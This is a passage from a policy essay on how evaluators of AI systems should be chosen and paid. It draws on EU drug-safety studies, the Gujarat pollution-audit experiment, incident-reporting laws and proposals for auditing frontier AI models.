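It is hard to tell how often authorities have used the ban. *Lessons learned on the design and the conduct of Post-Authorization Safety Studies* (Engel, Almas and colleagues, 2017) examined 189 plans that the EU's drug-safety committee reviewed between 2012 and 2015. The committee's comments were public for only 31% of submissions. The most common objections concerned design and feasibility, but the paper's list of objections had no category for promotion. About half of the studies were in the public register. Of the 57 plans that the researchers could read, 37 had no comparison group. Five of the six authors worked for QuintilesIMS, a firm that runs such research for drug companies, so their criticism of the plans' quality is somewhat more credible.

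German studies that began after the ban give reason to doubt its effect. *Impact of physicians' participation in non-interventional post-marketing studies on their prescription habits* covers 24 company studies from 2013 and 2014. After adjustment for earlier prescribing, participating doctors prescribed 8% more of the drug than similar non-participants during the study and 7% more in the following year. Thirteen of the 24 contracts contained a secrecy clause, and seven studies lacked a required report. Some of the 24 may not have been safety studies as the directive defines them. But if taking part raises prescriptions, almost any company study promotes the drug, and a literal reading of the ban would stop nearly all of them. The researchers proposed allowing such studies only if a regulator orders them or they are registered and soundly designed.

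The wording may also change. A new EU directive and regulation on medicines enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a news item from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. It would help to read the new text too before borrowing the rule for AI.

A direct copy for AI would be very hard to enforce. Every pilot promotes the product to some extent, because staff learn to use it and connect it to their records. Drug regulators also know which medicines are on sale and who owns them, but most AI products need no approval, so no authority has a list of products whose studies it could check.

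The limit on payments would transfer better, because an auditor can count hours and credits. In the invented pilot with family doctors, a similar limit would allow the $1,000 in credits that each practice used in the study and a fee for two hours of paperwork, but not the remaining $5,000 in credits. The limit would also have to cover discounts on later contracts, or vendors would move the money there.

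A narrower ban could also work. It would let vendors run any pilot, but call it a safety study only if they had registered the plan, kept payments within the limit and had someone other than the users check for errors. Consumer authorities could enforce this under existing laws on misleading advertising, at least for public claims, because they could compare documents and would not have to guess at motives. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act provides for authorities to approve plans for testing some high-risk systems in real conditions, but only before those systems go on sale. Extending this advance approval to pilots of products already on the market would require new legislation and more inspectors.

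### Laws on monitoring and incident reports

Some laws already require vendors or deployers to report harm, whatever the terms of their contract. The table lists the main ones for AI and the American rules on medical devices, which cover some AI products.

| Law | Who must do what | Time limit for reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendors monitor use and report serious incidents to authorities; deployers monitor use, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months | Vendors: 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread incidents | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
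| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions; hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | Usually 30 days for manufacturers and 10 working days for hospitals | In force |

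The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, so a European police force or employer that buys one today cannot yet rely on those duties.

SB 53 applies now but is aimed at disasters. Its "critical safety incidents" include injuries or deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A tenfold dosing error in a hospital's medicine list would not normally count. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests and provides only for anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, from which another customer of the same vendor would learn little.

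A private contract cannot cancel these duties. California's civil code says that a private agreement cannot contravene a law established for a public reason. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop employees who work on safety risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

Contracts still govern whatever the law leaves open, including whether a hospital may file a voluntary report, warn another customer or publish an error rate. They can also weaken compulsory reporting, because a deployer whose contract denies it access to the logs may never discover that it has something to report. A European employer that signs a three-year contract for hiring software in early 2027 should include the AI Act's monitoring and logging duties in it, because those duties will take effect during the contract's first year.

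## Deciding who chooses and pays the evaluator

A contract can stop a vendor from editing or withholding a report, but a tester chosen by the vendor may soften the report itself to keep the vendor's business. Suppose a testing firm charges the vendor of the medicine-list assistant $100,000 a year and hopes for four more years of work. A harsh report puts $400,000 of future income at risk. Disclosing the fee warns readers but doesn't remove that risk.

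A vendor can get a lenient report from honest testers. Suppose five firms disagree in good faith about which errors are serious. From the same 2,000 lists, they would report 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 serious errors. A vendor that knows how each firm judges errors will hire the one that would report 4. If someone else picks the firm at random, the expected count is 10.

Testers also have a reason to be strict, since a report that nobody believes is worth little to the vendor. Evidence from credit ratings suggests this is not always enough. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

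### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran the strongest direct test of a different arrangement. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but the rules were otherwise strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

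Everyone knew that the plants paid the auditors and that this was a conflict of interest, but the false reports continued. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

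The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
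- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants too. The auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

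Across all pollutants, auditors the plants hired falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

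Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was in water pollution; the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants faced the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

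Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test them separately, and some parts may not work alone. For example, a central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. The pollution that auditors reported jumped just when the bonuses began, which is weaker evidence that pay for accuracy helped. But no group of plants had the other three parts without the bonuses, so something else may have caused the jump. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund could not count on an 80% improvement.

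After the experiment, the regulator adopted random assignment and a predetermined fee, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* dates the reform to 2015. Both organisations had a stake in the study's success, and the rule change does not show that audit reports have stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues warned that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

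### How far the comparison with AI holds

The colleges could catch a false reading because pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement. Some AI systems are nearly as easy to check. A second pharmacist can compare an AI-drafted medicine list with the patient's records and will usually agree with the first about whether a dose is ten times too high. A claim that a frontier model could not help someone build a weapon is much harder to check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often don't state their criteria for a pass. If two evaluators reach different verdicts, a reader can't tell whether one was dishonest or used a different threshold.

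Re-checks are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a tester reviews 2,000 medicine lists that contain 10 serious errors, and a second team re-checks a random fifth of them. A tester who hid all 10 errors would have an 11% chance of escaping detection, and one who hid five would have a 33% chance. The second team could do better by secretly adding 20 lists with known errors to the tester's batch. A tester who reported only half of these would clearly be careless or dishonest.

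Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified testers. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were auditing the plants, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time. If only two teams can test for a particular biological risk, choosing between them at random changes little. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which no method of payment will fix.

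Evaluators may also need time to learn how a company works. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. A longer assignment saves effort, but it also gives the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

The largest difference between factory audits in Gujarat and evaluations of AI systems is access. A factory that refused an audit could lose its water and electricity, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment still submitted no report in a given year. An AI company can usually refuse an evaluation without such a penalty. Brundage and colleagues found that outside tests of frontier models rarely lasted more than a few weeks and that developers sometimes changed the model partway through. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a great improvement, but METR needed Anthropic's permission.

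The experiment is therefore a better guide for a hospital counting wrong doses than for a government judging whether a frontier company is safe.

### Six ways to pay

The table compares six sources of money for AI evaluation. It shows how each would probably work unless a law or contract provided otherwise.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can dismiss it | Who sets the questions | Who controls access |
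|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, or both sides by negotiation | The vendor |
| Deployers, jointly | The deployers | The deployers | The deployers | Deployers for the product in use; the vendor for the model behind it |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | The fund's managers, but companies can stop paying | The fund and the evaluator | Each company |
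| A compulsory levy | A public or independent body | The same body | The same body | Each company, unless the law compels access |
| Government, through a public institute | The government | The government, through the budget | The institute | Each company, unless the law compels access |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer | The vendor, but the insurer can refuse cover |

Changing who pays an evaluator rarely changes who controls access. An evaluator that takes no fee may still need the company's help. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the tokens, worth about $400,000, that METR used in its inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

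Deployers are in the best position to choose and pay the evaluator because they already have the product and often the logs, but they are not neutral. A hospital that has just bought an AI assistant may not want to learn that the purchase was a mistake. It may also wait for other hospitals to pay for the test and then read the results for free.

Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate results, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But that reason applies only to the losses they cover. An insurer might care little about wrong doses that pharmacists catch, even though these are an early warning. AI is also harder to insure than cars, because one fault in a widely used model could harm many customers at once.

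A public institute can set the test questions and also keep them secret from developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their makers have not seen, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first three tasks are in image analysis, so it provides little evidence yet about the safety of frontier models.

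Public funding can also bias an evaluation. A government may be lenient toward a company that it regards as a national asset, or toward a system that its own agencies use. It may also exaggerate a risk to justify a policy. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed US federal agencies to more partisan influence, which would make a federal evaluator's independence harder to guarantee.

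Charitable donors may also influence which risks evaluators study, though ties to donors don't make a finding false. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, which funds much of this field. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators with inside access mostly look at biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and at deception by models. Donors' concerns may explain part of this, but the companies worry about the same dangers. A hospital will find little in this work about whether a model recommends wrong doses.

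This resembles the industrial selection described earlier, except that a donor takes the company's place. Random assignment would not correct it if every evaluator in the pool relied on the same few donors. A mixture of funders would help more, especially if some were deployers who wanted answers about ordinary failures.

### Proposals for frontier models

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), an article in Tech Policy Press, contains the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each leading company would pay in about 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million for a company that invests $19 billion and $50 million for one that invests $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. It would rotate them after a set period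 and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

This plan removes the direct payment, but a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing. If five companies paid equal shares and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget, so its managers might hesitate to appoint a harsh assessor. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The federal clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would face the same threat, because its industry fee is opt-in.

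Brundage and colleagues describe auditors' work in more detail but do not settle how they should be paid. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet technically possible. They say auditors should examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses internally, and should not take its statements on trust. They also call for an official body to oversee the auditors, as the United States has for financial auditing.

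Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work. They also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet in a field with so few clients. A firm that earned all its income equally from six frontier companies would get about 17% from each.

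The proposal lists levies, insurers, regulator-run pools and payments from business customers as alternatives. It recommends none of them, because there is little evidence about which works best, but it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators helped write the proposal. Their employers would gain from more auditing, but would also face stricter rules under the proposal.

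The industry's position leaves more to the companies. Koivula and Tlaie had hoped that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, would start the pooled fund. Four days after their article appeared, the Forum published *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. The paper lists "sustainable funding models" among the subjects for future work.

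The Forum reasonably defends some of this discretion by pointing out that few organisations can do the work securely and that outsiders may lack the internal team's knowledge of a model. But those arguments are about timing and access, and they don't explain why the company under test should also choose its assessor.

### What had changed by December 2026

Outside auditing became much more common during 2026, but companies still made most of the choices about it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House that each would hire its own external auditor by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

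The companies also aim to have an independent committee of their board review compliance by the end of January 2027. That could help if the committee, rather than the managers whose work is under review, could appoint and dismiss the auditor.

Desai (2026) argued in *Schellman CEO*, a comment article in Fortune, that the White House agreement contains a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring them. The question is still a good one, because the agreement has no published deadline for checking the auditors' work, and re-checks were part of the package that worked in Gujarat.

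Under Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models should give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). Brundage and colleagues write that signatories must undergo independent evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. This improves access, but companies still find their own assessors.

California lawmakers passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Fathom supports the general model and describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets safety standards, licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies opt in. Fathom argues that this keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate.

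In Gujarat's old audit system, too, the state set the limits, the regulator certified the auditors, and the auditors competed for business. Competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Licensed AI verifiers might do better if they cared more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did, but a law could avoid the risk by assigning verifiers to companies and fixing the fee.

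Companies may accept compulsory audits more readily than they accept losing the choice of auditor. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports one plan for compulsory audits. Anthropic has said it would prefer that evaluators be paid with pooled or government money, but it pays Accenture itself.

### A version for twelve hospitals

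Deployers can act before a national scheme exists. The twelve hospitals that use the medicine-list assistant could agree on four qualified testing firms and ask their regional health authority to draw one by lot. That firm would review 2,000 lists from all twelve hospitals for a fixed fee, and a second firm would re-check 400 of them. At the review cost assumed earlier, the work would cost about $16,000, or $1,300 per hospital.

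The hospitals should agree in advance to publish the result and to draw lots again the next year. Otherwise they could drop a firm whose findings embarrassed them, just as a vendor could. The firms should also check lists from ordinary use, since a vendor that knew which lists were part of the test could take extra care with those.

The vendor could contribute to the cost, provided the money went into the common fund and gave it no say in the draw. The vendor could still refuse to show the testers the model's hidden instructions. The testers would then know how often the assistant made dangerous mistakes but might not be able to tell what caused them.
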